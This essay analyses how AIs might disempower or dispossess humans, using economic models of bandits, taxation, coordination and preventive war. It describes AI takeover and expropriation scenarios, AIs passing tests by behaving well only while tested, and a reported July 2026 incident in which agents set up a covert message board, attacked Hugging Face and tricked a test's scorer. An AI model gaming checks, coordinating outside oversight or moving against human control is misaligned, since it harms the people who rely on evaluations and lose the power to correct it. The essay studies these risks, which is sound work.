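The researcher Tom Davidson accepts that governments would have less reason to serve citizens, but he argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that some humans would still hold power, namely a small number of officials, executives and owners. If AIs do what these people want, he finds it hard to see how they would lose control. Defenders of the *Gradual Disempowerment* paper reply that leaders can lose their power while keeping their titles. For example, Britain's tax authority still collects money in the name of the King, who has almost no say over it. A critic of this example pointed out that English kings gave up their powers after rebellions and an execution, rather than through gradual, peaceful change.

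Davidson's objection matters because human rulers, however selfish, would probably care more about keeping humans alive than indifferent AIs would. But everyone else would still depend on the goodwill of rulers who no longer needed them.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, argues that humans can deal with disempowerment through politics because they will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. This protection is strong as long as only humans vote. If 8 trillion AIs gained equal votes, 8 billion humans would make up about 0.1 per cent of the electorate.

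Humans could also lose influence without AIs voting. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to rely increasingly on AIs to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. AI police might stop protests before they began. David Duvenaud, a co-author, told Robert Wiblin in an August 2025 interview that humans could lose control even if every AI did what it was told. He worried that unemployed people might become full-time activists for larger state payments, and that democracies might then fall behind governments that restricted civil liberties.

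*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz's response to the paper, concludes that humans probably wouldn't survive this process for long. A sceptic on LessWrong asked for a concrete story in which that happens, including how shareholders would lose their purchasing power and why no politician would win an election by promising to feed people instead of building more machines. These questions are hard to answer while people still have votes and property. The argument that humans could lose their influence is much stronger than the argument that they would starve, because starvation would require almost all of their protections to fail.

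### A tax meant to remove humans and a tax that happens to

Humans could lose the protection of both property and votes if AIs wrote the tax laws. In another exchange on LessWrong, a participant asked how he could afford land tax when his flat had room for several hundred server racks. His opponent answered that people could buy index funds, which would grow with the economy, and that land taxes would probably grow more slowly unless land became especially scarce. The first participant thought AIs wouldn't tolerate this. He expected them to vote to raise taxes on land or property until humans died out, because they could gain by it. His opponent replied that others could then do the same to the AIs.

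That reply is reasonable when AIs design a tax to get rid of humans. Such a tax is legal expropriation, and the AIs behind it have an instrumental reason to harm humans because they want the land humans would have to give up. The tax would fail if humans could always pay it. Other AIs that recognised its purpose might fear the precedent.

But AIs might adopt a ruinous tax without thinking about humans at all. The nineteenth-century American reformer Henry George proposed taxing the full value of land, excluding buildings. Asterisk's *The Georgist Roots of American Libertarianism* explains that taxes on income discourage work and taxes on capital discourage investment, but a tax on land can't reduce the amount of land. Economists as different as Milton Friedman and Joseph Stiglitz have supported the idea. Under George's full tax, people who used their land productively could afford to keep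 it, but nobody could live off its rising value.

AIs could favour this tax for the same reasons that human economists do. But it would remove the protection that owning a home gave the man in the example. Each year he would owe the state the rent on his land, and this bill would grow by 10 per cent while his income grew by 5. He could still pay it if he owned a large enough share of the whole economy, so buying index funds is sound advice for people who can afford plenty of them.

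The government could return the revenue in equal payments to everyone, but this might not help him either. Suppose 8 trillion AIs each occupy one unit of equally valuable land and 8 billion humans each occupy 300. Each payment would equal the tax on about 1.3 units, the average per resident, so a human would get back less than half of 1 per cent of what he paid.

An AI that votes for such a tax because it raises money efficiently has no instrumental reason to harm humans. It would vote the same way if the tax harmed no humans, just as the company would still build its reservoir if nobody lived on the site.

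Humans could lose their homes even if every AI obeyed the law. An AI that would never steal could sell a man's house to collect his unpaid tax, and another could buy it at a fair price. The sale would give AIs little new reason to fear for their own property, since they already pay the same tax. Even an obsolete AI with no job might not object because, unlike a human, it could store itself on a few disks and owe almost nothing. AIs living on their investments would have much more reason to oppose a tax on shares, which could ruin them too.

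It may be hard to tell the two motives apart. A tax on carbon atoms could be meant to conserve a useful material or to tax human bodies. AIs that wanted human land could support a general land tax and talk only about efficiency, so other AIs might never recognise it as robbery. The argument from precedent would then protect humans less than it does against open seizure.

While humans still controlled legislatures, they could try to protect themselves, for example by giving each person a tax-free plot large enough to live on. But if AIs later controlled the legislature, the exemption would last only as long as they chose to keep it. Repealing it would not take away anyone's title to land, but people who couldn't pay the tax could then lose their plots.

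## What economic models predict when the weaker side produces nothing

Economists have long argued that strong rulers leave their subjects enough to live on because people who starve can't be taxed, and a few have applied this reasoning to AI. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) models a superintelligent AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants something people own, such as an AI that makes paperclips and needs zinc. He argues that even if no government could punish this AI, it would often leave people part of their zinc so that they would produce more.

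In all of Thompson's cases, people make something that the AI wants. If AIs could do all work better and more cheaply, people might still own zinc mines, but AIs could run the mines without them. That would change the result in every case that relies on human work.

### People who can move to a rival

Suppose several equally strong AIs each control a territory. People can't punish the local AI, but they can move part of their zinc production to a rival that takes less. Each year the local AI can steal everything or it can *skim*, which means taking little enough that people stay. Let

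- S be what it gets in the year it steals everything;
- T be what it gets in each year of skimming;
- s be what it gets in each later year if it has stolen and people have left.

Thompson assumes that S is the largest and s the smallest. Let δ be the value to the AI of one unit next year, as a fraction of one unit now. Skimming for ever is then worth T / (1 − δ), and stealing is worth S + δs / (1 − δ). The AI does at least as well by skimming if

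δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the AI skims as long as δ is at least two thirds. Stealing would gain it 60 this year but lose it 30 in every later year. Restraint is therefore like an investment of 60 that returns 30 a year, and the AI would make it unless it could earn more than 50 per cent a year elsewhere.

People who produce nothing can't gain leverage over an AI by threatening to leave, because it would lose nothing if they left and might even prefer it. A rival would also have no reason to take them in, since they would need land and energy without producing anything in return.

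Wealthy people might still be welcome if they could bring their wealth with them, as the pensioner was in her adopted country. But they would have to leave before the local AI robbed them, and they couldn't take land or mines. Skilled workers are safer because their skills are hard to steal. A bandit who wants a good farmer's harvest every year has to leave the farmer alive and reasonably willing to work. If robots run the farm, the bandit can take both and doesn't need the owner.

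### The settled bandit

People may have nowhere to go, either because the AIs collude or because one is much stronger than the rest. Thompson expects such an AI to rule like a tax collector, based on the economist Mancur Olson's theory of dictatorship.

Olson (1993) writes in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* that he came to his theory while reading about China in the 1920s. The warlord Feng Yu-hsiang ruled his territory by force and taxed it, but most people there apparently much preferred him to roving bandits such as White Wolf, whose army he defeated. A roving bandit takes everything he can carry, since another bandit would take whatever he left. A bandit who settles down and keeps other bandits out can take from the same people every year, so he gains if they have a reason to plant crops. He therefore takes only part of the harvest and forbids anyone else to kill or rob his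 taxpayers.

Suppose people would produce 100 units a year if nobody taxed them, and that output falls in proportion to the tax rate t. Output is then 100(1 − t), and the bandit collects

100t(1 − t).

At a tax rate of 10 per cent, people produce 90 units and the ruler gets 9. At 90 per cent he also gets 9, because people produce only 10. He gets the most at 50 per cent, when people produce 50 and he takes 25. An AI in his position would have a purely selfish reason to leave people half of what they made.

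But 25 units a year is the most the AI can get from the land while people live on it. If it could earn 40 a year by using the land itself, it would gain 15 a year by removing them. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, an income of 15 a year is worth 300 units today, so the AI would be willing to spend up to 300 on removing them. Olson compares the settled bandit to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, rather than a wolf hunting elk. But a rancher who could earn more by growing wheat would have a reason to stop protecting the herd and sell it.

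Tax revenue falls as people produce less. If they could produce only 20 units untaxed, the best rate would still be 50 per cent but would bring in only 5 units. The AI might not get even that much, because if people needed 20 units to survive, any tax would starve them. Olson makes a similar point about hunter-gatherers, who had little reason to keep slaves because a captive produced too little beyond his own food to make guarding him worthwhile. Even if this kept a band safe from slavery, a stronger neighbour could still take its hunting grounds.

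*Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) reaches a similar conclusion about humans. Its economic model predicts that mass killings are most likely where natural resources bring in a lot of income, labour is unproductive, society is polarised and institutions limit how groups can share the income. Killers lose their victims' labour but no longer have to share income from resources such as oil or diamonds. Esteban and colleagues found support for the role of natural resources and other factors in the model in data on countries and ethnic groups. Those killings took place between human groups in conflict, so we can't infer from them how often an AI would kill people who posed no threat. They do suggest that low productivity can add to the danger when people live among valuable resources.

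### What a patient ruler would do

In Thompson's version of the settled bandit, the AI chooses each year between taxing people and taking everything. The inequality from the previous case still applies, but T is now the yearly tax. The AI gets less after a seizure because people who have lost everything have little reason to work.

Thompson uses single letters for these amounts, so his formula doesn't distinguish between what people produce and what they already own. Suppose people own land and mines worth 100 units to the AI, which can tax half their output every year. If it seizes everything, it gets the land, the mines and this year's output, but only a tenth of the former output in each later year. The last column below gives the highest yearly return the AI could earn elsewhere and still prefer taxing people to seizing everything.

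| Human output | Gain from seizing everything | Yearly tax | Yearly gain after a seizure | Return on restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 50 | 10 | 27% |
| 10 | 110 | 5 | 1 | 3.8% |
| 1 | 101 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4% |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

When people produce nothing, an AI that values the future even slightly less than the present would seize everything they own. If they also owned nothing, the AI would gain nothing whether or not it tried to seize anything.

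Thompson expects AIs to be very patient because they can back themselves up and have no natural lifespan. But a patient AI would still care about returns, and it could invest the property it stole. In an economy that doubled every year, it could earn about 100 per cent a year on that property, and at that rate even people who produced as much as those in the first row of the table would not be worth sparing.

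Some AI safety researchers have suggested building AIs that care only about the near future, to give them less reason to seek power. Thompson warns that this could backfire, because a short-sighted AI would rob people whom a patient one would tax. Olson found the same problem among dictators. A ruler who expects to last one more year gains by confiscating anything worth more than a year's taxes on it, and his subjects can't rely on his promises because no judge can enforce them. But once people produce nothing, even a patient AI has a reason to rob them, so making AIs more patient would no longer help.

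The result is similar if people live on income from property. In the tax example, output falls because taxpayers work less. But suppose a family owns a robot-run solar farm that earns 100 units a year whatever the family does. A 100 per cent tax would then raise the most money. It would discourage the family from investing in another solar farm, but the AI could use the revenue to build one itself.

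An AI would also lose its reason to provide public services if people produced nothing. In Olson's theory, a ruler who receives a third of any increase in output will keep spending on roads or police as long as each extra unit of spending raises output by at least three units. Thompson similarly argues that even an AI that enslaved people would give them food, healthcare and education if this increased what it could extract from them over time. Such an AI would vaccinate miners to keep them working, but it would gain nothing by vaccinating people who never worked.

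Real dictators have often treated productive people worse than this theory predicts. The Marginal Revolution blog post *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Olson treats settled bandits as profit maximisers, which Stalin and Mao were not. Both presided over famines that killed millions of the farmers who fed their states. Thompson's AI might fit Olson's theory better, since he assumes that it always chooses the most efficient way to reach its goal. But that would help only people whose work it wanted. If an AI that maximised profits could earn 40 units from land that brought in 25 in taxes, it would have reason to remove the residents, while a careless or sentimental ruler might leave them alone.

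### An AI that has to pay in advance

In Thompson's harshest case, an AI has only one chance to take something from people and no interest in what they make afterwards. This could happen if many AIs were competing for the same people and none could count on keeping them. If people mined a lot of zinc, the AI would take it all, so they mine only what they need for themselves and offer to mine more if the AI pays first.

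Thompson adapted this case from the economist Peter Leeson's work on bandits in precolonial west central Africa. The AI can't steal zinc that nobody has mined yet, so it has to choose between paying for it and leaving people alone. If it pays, people mine the zinc and hand it over. If they break their promise to do so, the AI comes back and takes what little they have.

Let E be what the AI gains from the trade, I what it gains by ignoring people and getting its resources elsewhere, and β the value to it of one unit at delivery, as a fraction of one unit at payment. The AI pays in advance if βE ≥ I, or

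β ≥ I / E.

If E is 50 and I is 45, the AI trades as long as β is at least 0.9. So an AI with no long-term interest in people can still be patient enough to wait for one delivery.

As people produce less, E falls, but the AI can still get resources elsewhere. Once E is below 45, trade stops because no value of β between 0 and 1 is high enough to sustain it. People then can't threaten the AI by refusing to work, because it doesn't depend on their labor.

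In Thompson's model, the AI then ignores people instead of robbing them, which agrees with Barnett's claim that the weak aren't worth attacking. Thompson justifies this by assuming that the AI would gain less from robbing very poor people than from using the same energy, computing power and attention elsewhere. The assumption is reasonable if all they have is a little zinc. But if their village stood on land worth 60 units to the AI, it would gain more by taking the land than the 45 units it could get elsewhere. An AI that could copy itself might also be able to do both.

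People who own a lot of property but don't work are in a worse position than Thompson's miners. The miners can leave their zinc in the ground until the AI has paid, but land, houses and power stations already exist, so their owners can't protect them by refusing to produce.

### Comparative advantage

Thompson also gives a reason why a superintelligent AI might want human work. Even if it were better than people at mining zinc, its time might be better spent designing spacecraft. This is the principle of *comparative advantage*: two parties can both gain from trade even when one of them is better at everything.

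Suppose that in a day a person can mine 1 tonne of zinc or make 1 design, while an AI can mine 100 tonnes or make 1,000 designs. The AI gives up 10 designs for every tonne it mines, and the person gives up only 1. If the person mines a tonne and sells it to the AI for 5 designs, she ends the day with 5 designs instead of the 1 she could have made. The AI gives up 5 designs for the tonne instead of the 10 it would have given up by mining it.

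The principle guarantees this gain, but not a living wage, as long as the two sides give up different amounts and trading is free. The AI would never give more than 10 designs for the tonne, a hundredth of what it makes in a day. If running the AI for a day cost $20, the person could earn at most 20 cents. An AI that was ten times faster at both jobs and cost no more to run would cut this to 2 cents, and it wouldn't be worth hiring her at any wage if dealing with her took more than 2 cents' worth of effort.

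Comparative advantage compares trading with not trading, so a worker who can feed herself from her own field is no worse off when an AI offers her 20 cents for a day's work. Restrepo's argument that total wages would not fall also relies on workers being able to live without trading with AIs. A landless worker who can't rent a field because AIs will pay more for it doesn't have that option.

The theory also assumes a fixed set of trading partners. It shows how an AI can gain from trading with a person, but not whether it would gain more by replacing her. Suppose the land and energy she lives on could run a second AI. Trading with her lets the first AI make 5 more designs a day, but the second AI would make 1,000. Soares was describing this kind of replacement when he predicted that a capable AI would rearrange people's atoms into better trading partners.

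Britain's horses lost work to engines that did their jobs better, despite comparative advantage. Their owners could have kept them employed by charging less, but the price would have been too low to cover their feed. The number of horses fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to fewer than two million in 1924. Unlike horses, people can own property, which they could live on if AIs respected their ownership. But comparative advantage gives AIs no reason to respect human property when they could gain more by taking it.

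Thompson's point about spacecraft depends on processing power being scarce. An AI wouldn't have to use its best processors for mining. It could run a small program on a cheap machine, and people would keep the work only if they could live on less than the machine cost to build and run.

### The economy as a jungle

*Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) models a society in which people are ranked by strength and can take anything from anyone weaker. The stronger person loses nothing by taking, and people cannot form alliances.

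In one of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, there are ten houses for ten people of different strengths, and each person can use only one. The strongest takes the house she likes best, the next strongest takes his favourite of the rest, and so on. The weakest person still gets a house, though perhaps a bad one, but only because each person's ability to consume is limited. They admit that without such a limit the strongest would get everything and the model would be uninteresting.

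Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, adds a paperclip-making AI that is stronger than any human. Because humans can't form alliances in the model, the AI is in effect stronger than all of them together. Gans concludes that it will take everything unless its wants are limited. Human output has no role in this result because the AI takes resources that already exist and that nobody has to keep producing.

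An AI's wants may look limited only because its technology limits what it can use. A machine that can make paperclips only from certain metals has no use for a forest, but if it learns to make them from wood, it has a reason to cut the forest down. Even a fixed target might not limit its wants. Gans cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's worry that an AI told to make exactly a million paperclips could never be certain it had counted correctly, and might use more and more resources to check.

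Limited wants protect people only if the stronger AIs' combined wants are less than the available resources. If there are 1,000 units of resources and each AI wants 150, one AI leaves 850, but seven could take everything and leave people with nothing. The remaining resources must also include what people need. People could not live on a planet without farmland or breathable air, even if most of its rock were untouched.

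In a further version of the model, the AI has to spend resources to become more powerful. It robs the weakest people first and uses what it takes to become strong enough to rob others. Let f(s) be what people of strength s own, and c(s) the cost of reaching that strength. The AI goes on to take everything if

f(s) > c′(s)

at every level of strength, where c′(s) is the cost of becoming slightly stronger. Robbing the rich is expensive when they are also powerful. If they have lost their soldiers and police, they are near the bottom of the ranking, and the AI needs to spend very little to reach them.

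Gans also argues that the AI might never seek this power. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by building other AIs that specialise in particular tasks. To become powerful, the paperclip AI would have to build an AI whose goal was power. That AI would be stronger and have a different goal from the paperclip AI, so it might take the paperclip AI's resources along with everyone else's. Gans concludes that the paperclip AI would not build it. The paperclip AI could still build research AIs, because they would not become powerful enough to take its resources.

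This restraint would survive even if humans produced nothing, because the paperclip AI holds back out of fear of the AI it would create, not because it needs human work. But Gans's assumptions are strong. He accepts that the result fails if an AI can improve itself while keeping its original goals. Thompson similarly assumes an AI strong enough to control any other AIs it creates. The paperclip AI also starts with no power, whereas AIs that had gradually taken over soldiering and policing would not need to build a new AI to become powerful.

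Gans argues that if the AI stayed powerless, it could get resources only by voluntary trade, so humans could not end up worse off. But a trade can hurt people who aren't part of it, such as tenants who are priced out when AIs buy up land.

### Restraints that don't depend on human output

If people produced nothing, an AI would have no reason to keep them for their taxes, pay them in advance or worry that they might leave. It could still have reasons not to rob them, such as fear of punishment, the effort involved, limited wants, or fear of setting a precedent that other AIs might later use against it.

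Thompson's starting case, before he makes the AI too strong to punish, is an example of the first of these. The AI can trade for zinc or steal it, and a government can punish theft, for instance by cutting off the AI's electricity or keeping a deposit it paid as a guarantee of good behaviour. The government will do this if enforcement costs less than letting the AI keep the zinc. The AI expects this and trades, because being punished would be worse than paying. A government can protect a retired person's zinc in the same way as a miner's. But humans who have lost their political and military relevance no longer control the government, so someone else would have to punish the AI.

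Thompson suggests that people might also pay an AI to do them less harm. He considers a self-sufficient AI that doesn't want people's resources but harms them through, for example, pollution. If the pollution does 100 units of damage and the AI could prevent it for 30, both sides gain from any payment between 30 and 100. People who don't work could still pay out of what they own. But an AI that wanted nothing they had would not accept payment, and one that did want their property might take it and keep polluting. Payment would therefore work best if something else already stopped the AI from stealing.

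A further restraint comes from a formal version of Olson's theory, and it becomes stronger as people earn less. McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, show that a ruling majority with incomes of its own takes less from others than a dictator would, and takes nothing if it earns a large enough part of all income. Suppose AIs rule, earn a fraction a of all income, and can collect money from humans only through a tax that everyone pays at the same rate. They then share the revenue among themselves. If output is again 100(1 − t), their total income is

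100(1 − t)[a + t(1 − a)].

If AIs earn nothing, the most profitable rate at which they can tax humans is 50 per cent, as it is for the settled bandit. If they earn a third of all income, it is 25 per cent. If they earn half or more, it is zero, because the tax would reduce their own earnings by more than it raised from humans. If humans received only 1 per cent of all income, AIs would be far above that threshold and would lose money by taxing them.

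This protection works only if AIs can't rewrite the law to tax only humans. It also doesn't cover a heavy land tax, which would leave the AIs' earnings intact and could still benefit them if they owned little land relative to their income.

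## Whether AIs would act together against humans

To rob or tax only humans, AIs would have to agree on a plan, divide the proceeds and trust one another to stop there. Assadi argues that the robbery would set a frightening precedent. That argument depends on such cooperation being hard, because an AI has reason to fear the precedent only if it fears other AIs. If one AI held all the power, or if AIs could bind themselves never to rob one another, seizing human property would not increase any AI's own risk of ruin, so even a small amount would be worth taking.

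Assadi describes property law as a *focal point*, a rule, like driving on the left, that people follow largely because they expect others to. AIs might switch to a different focal point if the benefits outweighed the disruption. He considers three candidates: property rights for a single dominant AI, for AIs that coordinate far better than humans do, and for all AIs and no humans.

### A single AI that needs nobody

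Assadi admits that precedent wouldn't restrain an AI that needed nobody else, but he thinks such an AI is unlikely to appear, because it would have to outgrow the rest of the world before anyone caught up. How likely this is depends on how fast AI progresses. If AIs' abilities double every year, a developer with an eight-week lead has an AI about 11 per cent more capable than its nearest rival's. If they double every week, the same lead makes its AI 256 times as capable. Slow progress also gives AIs years to build up savings and find business partners under human law.

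In an AXRP interview, Daniel Filan asked Assadi about two mixed cases: one AI that slowly pulls ahead without rivals, and 20 AIs that all improve very fast. Assadi thought both were more dangerous than many AIs improving slowly, but less dangerous than a single AI improving fast.

People who expect very fast progress usually have in mind a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AIs use existing chips to improve AI software, and the improved AIs then improve it faster. Assadi relies on a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, in which the outcome depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles.

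Suppose AIs do all the research, and work faster in proportion to their efficiency. If r is 1.5, doubling the total research multiplies efficiency by 2^1.5, or about 2.8. The next doubling takes twice as much work, but the AIs work 2.8 times as fast, so it takes 71 per cent as long and progress accelerates. If r is 0.7, the next doubling takes 23 per cent longer and progress slows down.

Estimates of r are very noisy. Assadi most trusts the estimate for the chess program Stockfish, which is also the lowest, because it uses a continuous record of changes to the code. For soybean yields r is below 1, while estimates for computer chips run from 2.5 to 5. He thinks r has perhaps a 50 per cent chance of having recently been above 1 in AI, but AI researchers were also getting more chips and data then. In a software explosion, nobody would have time to build many more chips, and AIs would have to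 generate all their own data. An AI can discover new facts about chess using only its computer, but not about geography. Assadi therefore gives an explosion only a 5 to 10 per cent chance.

By autumn 2026 AIs were helping with AI research, but probably not enough for the process to sustain itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask how strong the feedback must be for progress to keep accelerating without extra researchers or chips. In their model, it does so if

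(return to research) × (effect of better AIs on research) × (effect of better software on AIs) > 1.

They set the return to research at about 1, assuming that research effort and software efficiency have both been tripling every year. They measure AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, and put the effect of better software at 6.5, so tripling software efficiency adds about seven points. For the product to exceed 1, each extra point has to make AI research at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest around 9 per cent, which gives a product of about 0.6.

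Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In an earlier note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, two of them called the calculation a very loose first draft and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Other evidence suggests that AIs were not yet driving the research. Anthropic judged in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing its research staff and did not cross the company's threshold for a dramatic acceleration. METR had six AI models try to speed up the training of a small language model. Human contributors had already made this training many times faster, while The Decoder reports that AI agents had made only small contributions. But researchers were using AI much more. An OpenAI chart reproduced in Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's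 spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August, though spending doesn't measure how much faster the research went.

If the feedback is already at 60 per cent of the required strength and still growing, a 5 per cent chance of acceleration would look too low. But Assadi's estimate is for a full explosion, and an acceleration could run out of chips or data long before reaching one. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that AIs might become much better at improving AI software but not as much better at other work. Such an AI would still depend on others to run mines, factories and power stations, so it would have partners who could be alarmed by its actions.

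### AIs that coordinate far better than humans

AIs might come to see humans as unable to take part in their agreements, much as people don't sign contracts with ants. On AXRP, Filan argued that language gave humans an enormous advantage over other animals in working together, and that it would be a strange coincidence if no further advance of that kind were possible. For example, AIs might learn to simulate a partner accurately enough to know whether it would cheat. AIs that could do this might respect only one another's property.

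Assadi replies that ants, like Barnett's mosquitoes, can't understand an offer. If ants could, people might hire them to clean pipes, an example from the researcher Katja Grace. Humans already understand wages, sales and ownership. They would not need to understand the AIs' most advanced arrangements, just as a beach ice cream seller doesn't need to understand Amazon's corporate structure for his cart to be safe from Amazon. AIs without the new ability would also object to a rule against poor coordinators, as would AIs that expected their successors to coordinate even better.

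But the ice cream seller is safe partly because Amazon doesn't control the police and courts, whereas AIs might. Assadi's argument that the old rules would stay in force also depends on AIs finding it hard to set up new ones among themselves, and better coordination would make that easier.

### Why rational parties can fail to agree

Assadi draws on bargaining theory to argue that two obstacles can stop even fully rational parties from reaching a deal: hidden information and promises that nobody can enforce. Assadi is replying to some people who expect very capable AIs to act as one because they think failures to cooperate come from poor reasoning.

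Suppose two AIs want human land worth 100 units. They can divide it, or fight over it and lose 10 units each in the fighting. If both know that each would win half the time, each expects to gain 50 − 10 = 40 from fighting, so both prefer any division that gives each more than 40. But if each has secret weapons and believes it would win 70 per cent of the time, each demands at least 60, and there isn't enough land to satisfy both. They could correct the mistake by revealing their weapons, but a secret weapon may be much less useful once a rival has seen it.

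Two AIs can fail to make a deal because a promise between them can't be enforced, even if they hide nothing from each other. Suppose an AI with 100 units of its own can gain 40 more by joining a stronger AI in robbing humans. The stronger AI promises not to turn on it afterwards, and may mean it, but by then the stronger AI will have many more computers and nothing will hold it to its word. The weaker AI ends up with 140 units if its partner keeps the promise and nothing if it doesn't. It does better by staying out if it thinks the chance of betrayal is above 40/140, or about 29 per cent.

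Even if robbing humans set no example for others, an AI might fear that what they took would make its partner dangerous, especially if the loot consisted of computers or weapons. The AIs might still go ahead if they could divide the loot so that their relative strength stayed the same.

### Readable code, shared weights and treaty bots

AIs might have ways around these obstacles that people lack. If AIs could read each other's code and prove that they would keep a promise, they wouldn't have to rely on trust. Assadi objects that AIs built as neural networks don't have code that can be read this way. Their behaviour comes from *weights*, the huge set of numbers that training produces, which even the AI itself can't read as rules. He thinks exchanging weights might help somewhat, but is not sure it would give AIs an advantage over people, since people's brains can also be scanned.

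Weights would reveal more than this comparison implies. A business partner could learn little from a brain scan about whether someone will cheat, but a rival with an AI's weights can run a copy of it. On AXRP, Assadi himself said that before starting a business with someone, he would like to simulate the person in a thousand situations to check for fraud. AIs could do roughly this with one another's weights. Still, an AI might recognise the tests and behave well only during them, or hand over the weights of a more honest model than the one that makes its decisions. Sharing its own weights would also let a rival search a copy of it for weaknesses.

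Assadi finds *treaty bots* more intriguing, which are AIs that the parties to an agreement build together to enforce it. But one party could secretly add a back door, and less sophisticated parties might be unable to inspect the design. A treaty bot would also need enough power to punish the strongest party, so the builders might create something more dangerous than any of them.

He concludes that AIs will probably coordinate better than people but will still have some coordination problems. Those problems may not be enough to support his argument, because AIs could gain by robbing humans without solving all of them. Suppose humans own 5 per cent as much as AIs do, and the precedent of robbing them would increase each AI's risk of losing everything by 10 percentage points. Leaving aside any wider damage to the economy, the AIs would do better not to rob them. But if a treaty prevented nine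 tenths of the extra risk, the increase would be only one percentage point, and the AIs would gain by robbing humans.

Treaties would work less well against AIs that don't exist yet. An AI might worry most about newer, stronger models, which would not have signed the treaty and might be able to defeat a treaty bot from an earlier generation. The signatories could try to control who builds new AIs, but that would take a much broader agreement than one to divide up human land.

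### Whether AIs would take the same side

A rule that protected all AIs and no humans would be easier to adopt if AIs saw themselves as one group. Barnett doubts that they would form a natural coalition against all humans, although he expects some AIs to coordinate much better than people do. One of the writers whose essay he was criticising replied that AIs would have an obvious incentive to collude, because by disempowering humans they could divide the world's resources among themselves instead of sharing them with humans. If AIs were able to take over together, the writer saw little reason for them to trade with humans instead.

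AIs could gain as a group by taking human property, but they might not be able to agree on how to divide it. Suppose three equally strong AIs split it up. Any two of them could then take the third's share. The third might offer one of the others a larger share to change sides, and the AI left out could then make a better offer. Whatever the division, some pair of AIs could gain by changing it, so AIs that expected this might prefer to keep rules that protect everyone.

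Whether many AIs would act as one depends on their goals. Another of Barnett's critics argued that people specialise and trade because they can't copy skills from one brain to another, whereas AIs can copy and merge their weights, so an AI society might in effect become a single individual. Barnett replied that the number of AIs depends on how you count them, as with ants, which are individuals but also parts of a colony. A million copies of an AI would have no reason to fear one another if they all wanted as many paperclips as possible and didn't care which copy made them, but they might have to bargain if each wanted its own paperclips.

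Assadi points out that most divisions of the world into two camps don't lead to war, even when they seem natural. He and Filan also discussed on AXRP whether AIs might develop nationalist ideologies, perhaps one for each model. Such ideologies could set AIs against one another as well as against humans.

But AIs could adopt a rule that harms humans without being loyal to one another or fighting a war. Rival political parties in a city can easily agree to tax hotel rooms, because most hotel guests vote elsewhere. Parties of AIs that disagreed about almost everything might likewise agree to tax only humans, if humans had no votes. They would still have to decide how to spend the money, but legislatures do that every year under existing rules. A small tax also wouldn't make any AI much stronger than the others, so they would have less to fear from one another than if they seized all human property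 at once.

### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

AI agents have already cooperated on a large scale without permission. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found about an incident at OpenAI. The agents were running in separate, closed-off environments and taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each had to break into a piece of software and obtain a hidden code.

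One agent decided it could not solve its task legitimately and used a shared file store to set up a message board. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had posted there, and they soon found a way to cheat that worked across the test. About 1,200 agents used the board over the week that the investigators studied. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, most often to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Some ended their own runs to gather information for the others. At least one agent refused to join the attack because it considered it malicious.

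These agents found one another and organised within hours, so it would be unwise to assume that AIs will be too disorganised to act together. But they were not rivals with property of their own. Most of the activity came from one internal OpenAI model, and Greenblatt estimates that the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5 per cent. The agents were also trying to learn how the scorer works, and that knowledge is just as useful to an agent after 700 others have it, whereas land has to be divided among its owners. And because the agents owned nothing, they never had to decide whether a partner might use its share of the gains to take their property.

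The agents that ended their own runs are more relevant to Assadi's argument, because an AI that readily gives up its own prospects to help a group would not be deterred by the risk that the group might later rob it. But these agents gave up one attempt at a test, not savings they had spent decades building for their own goals.

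## Whether the danger is greatest before humans become weak

Barnett and Assadi mostly discuss humans who can no longer stop AIs. Even if AIs would leave such people alone, humans first have to get through the years in which they are losing power but can still switch AIs off, retrain them or bomb their data centres. AIs have the most to gain from removing humans as a threat during those years. AIs that join forces to rob humans have to worry that their partners will rob them later, but an AI whose developer is about to shut it down has no such worry, because it will lose everything anyway if it does nothing.

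### Why falling power can start a war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why states fight at all. War harms both sides, so there should be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon finds a gap in the common explanation of *preventive war*, which is that a declining state attacks because it fears what a rising rival will do later. The rising state doesn't want a war while it is weak, so it could offer concessions, and the explanation has to show why no offer is good enough.

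His answer is what he calls a *commitment problem*, in which a promise cannot be enforced. The rising state will gain by breaking the deal once it is stronger, and the declining state knows this in advance, so the two can fight even if they understand each other's strength and motives perfectly. The same kind of problem could also keep two AIs from robbing humans together.

Suppose humans and AIs are in dispute over resources worth 100 units. Humans would win a conflict now with a probability of 60 per cent, but in ten years only with a probability of 5 per cent. Fighting costs each side 15 units whenever it happens. Fighting now is worth

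0.60 × 100 − 15 = 45

units to humans, and 40 − 15 = 25 to AIs. Both would prefer a peaceful division that gave humans anything between 45 and 75.

In ten years, fighting would be worth 5 − 15 = −10 to humans, so they would rather give up everything than fight. AIs would get 95 − 15 = 80 from a war. If AIs had promised to leave humans 45, keeping the promise would leave AIs only 55, so they would do better to break it even if humans fought back. AIs would concede at most 20 to avoid a war, and they wouldn't have to concede anything to people who would not fight. Humans who foresee this do better by attacking now, although the war destroys 30 units that the two sides could have shared.

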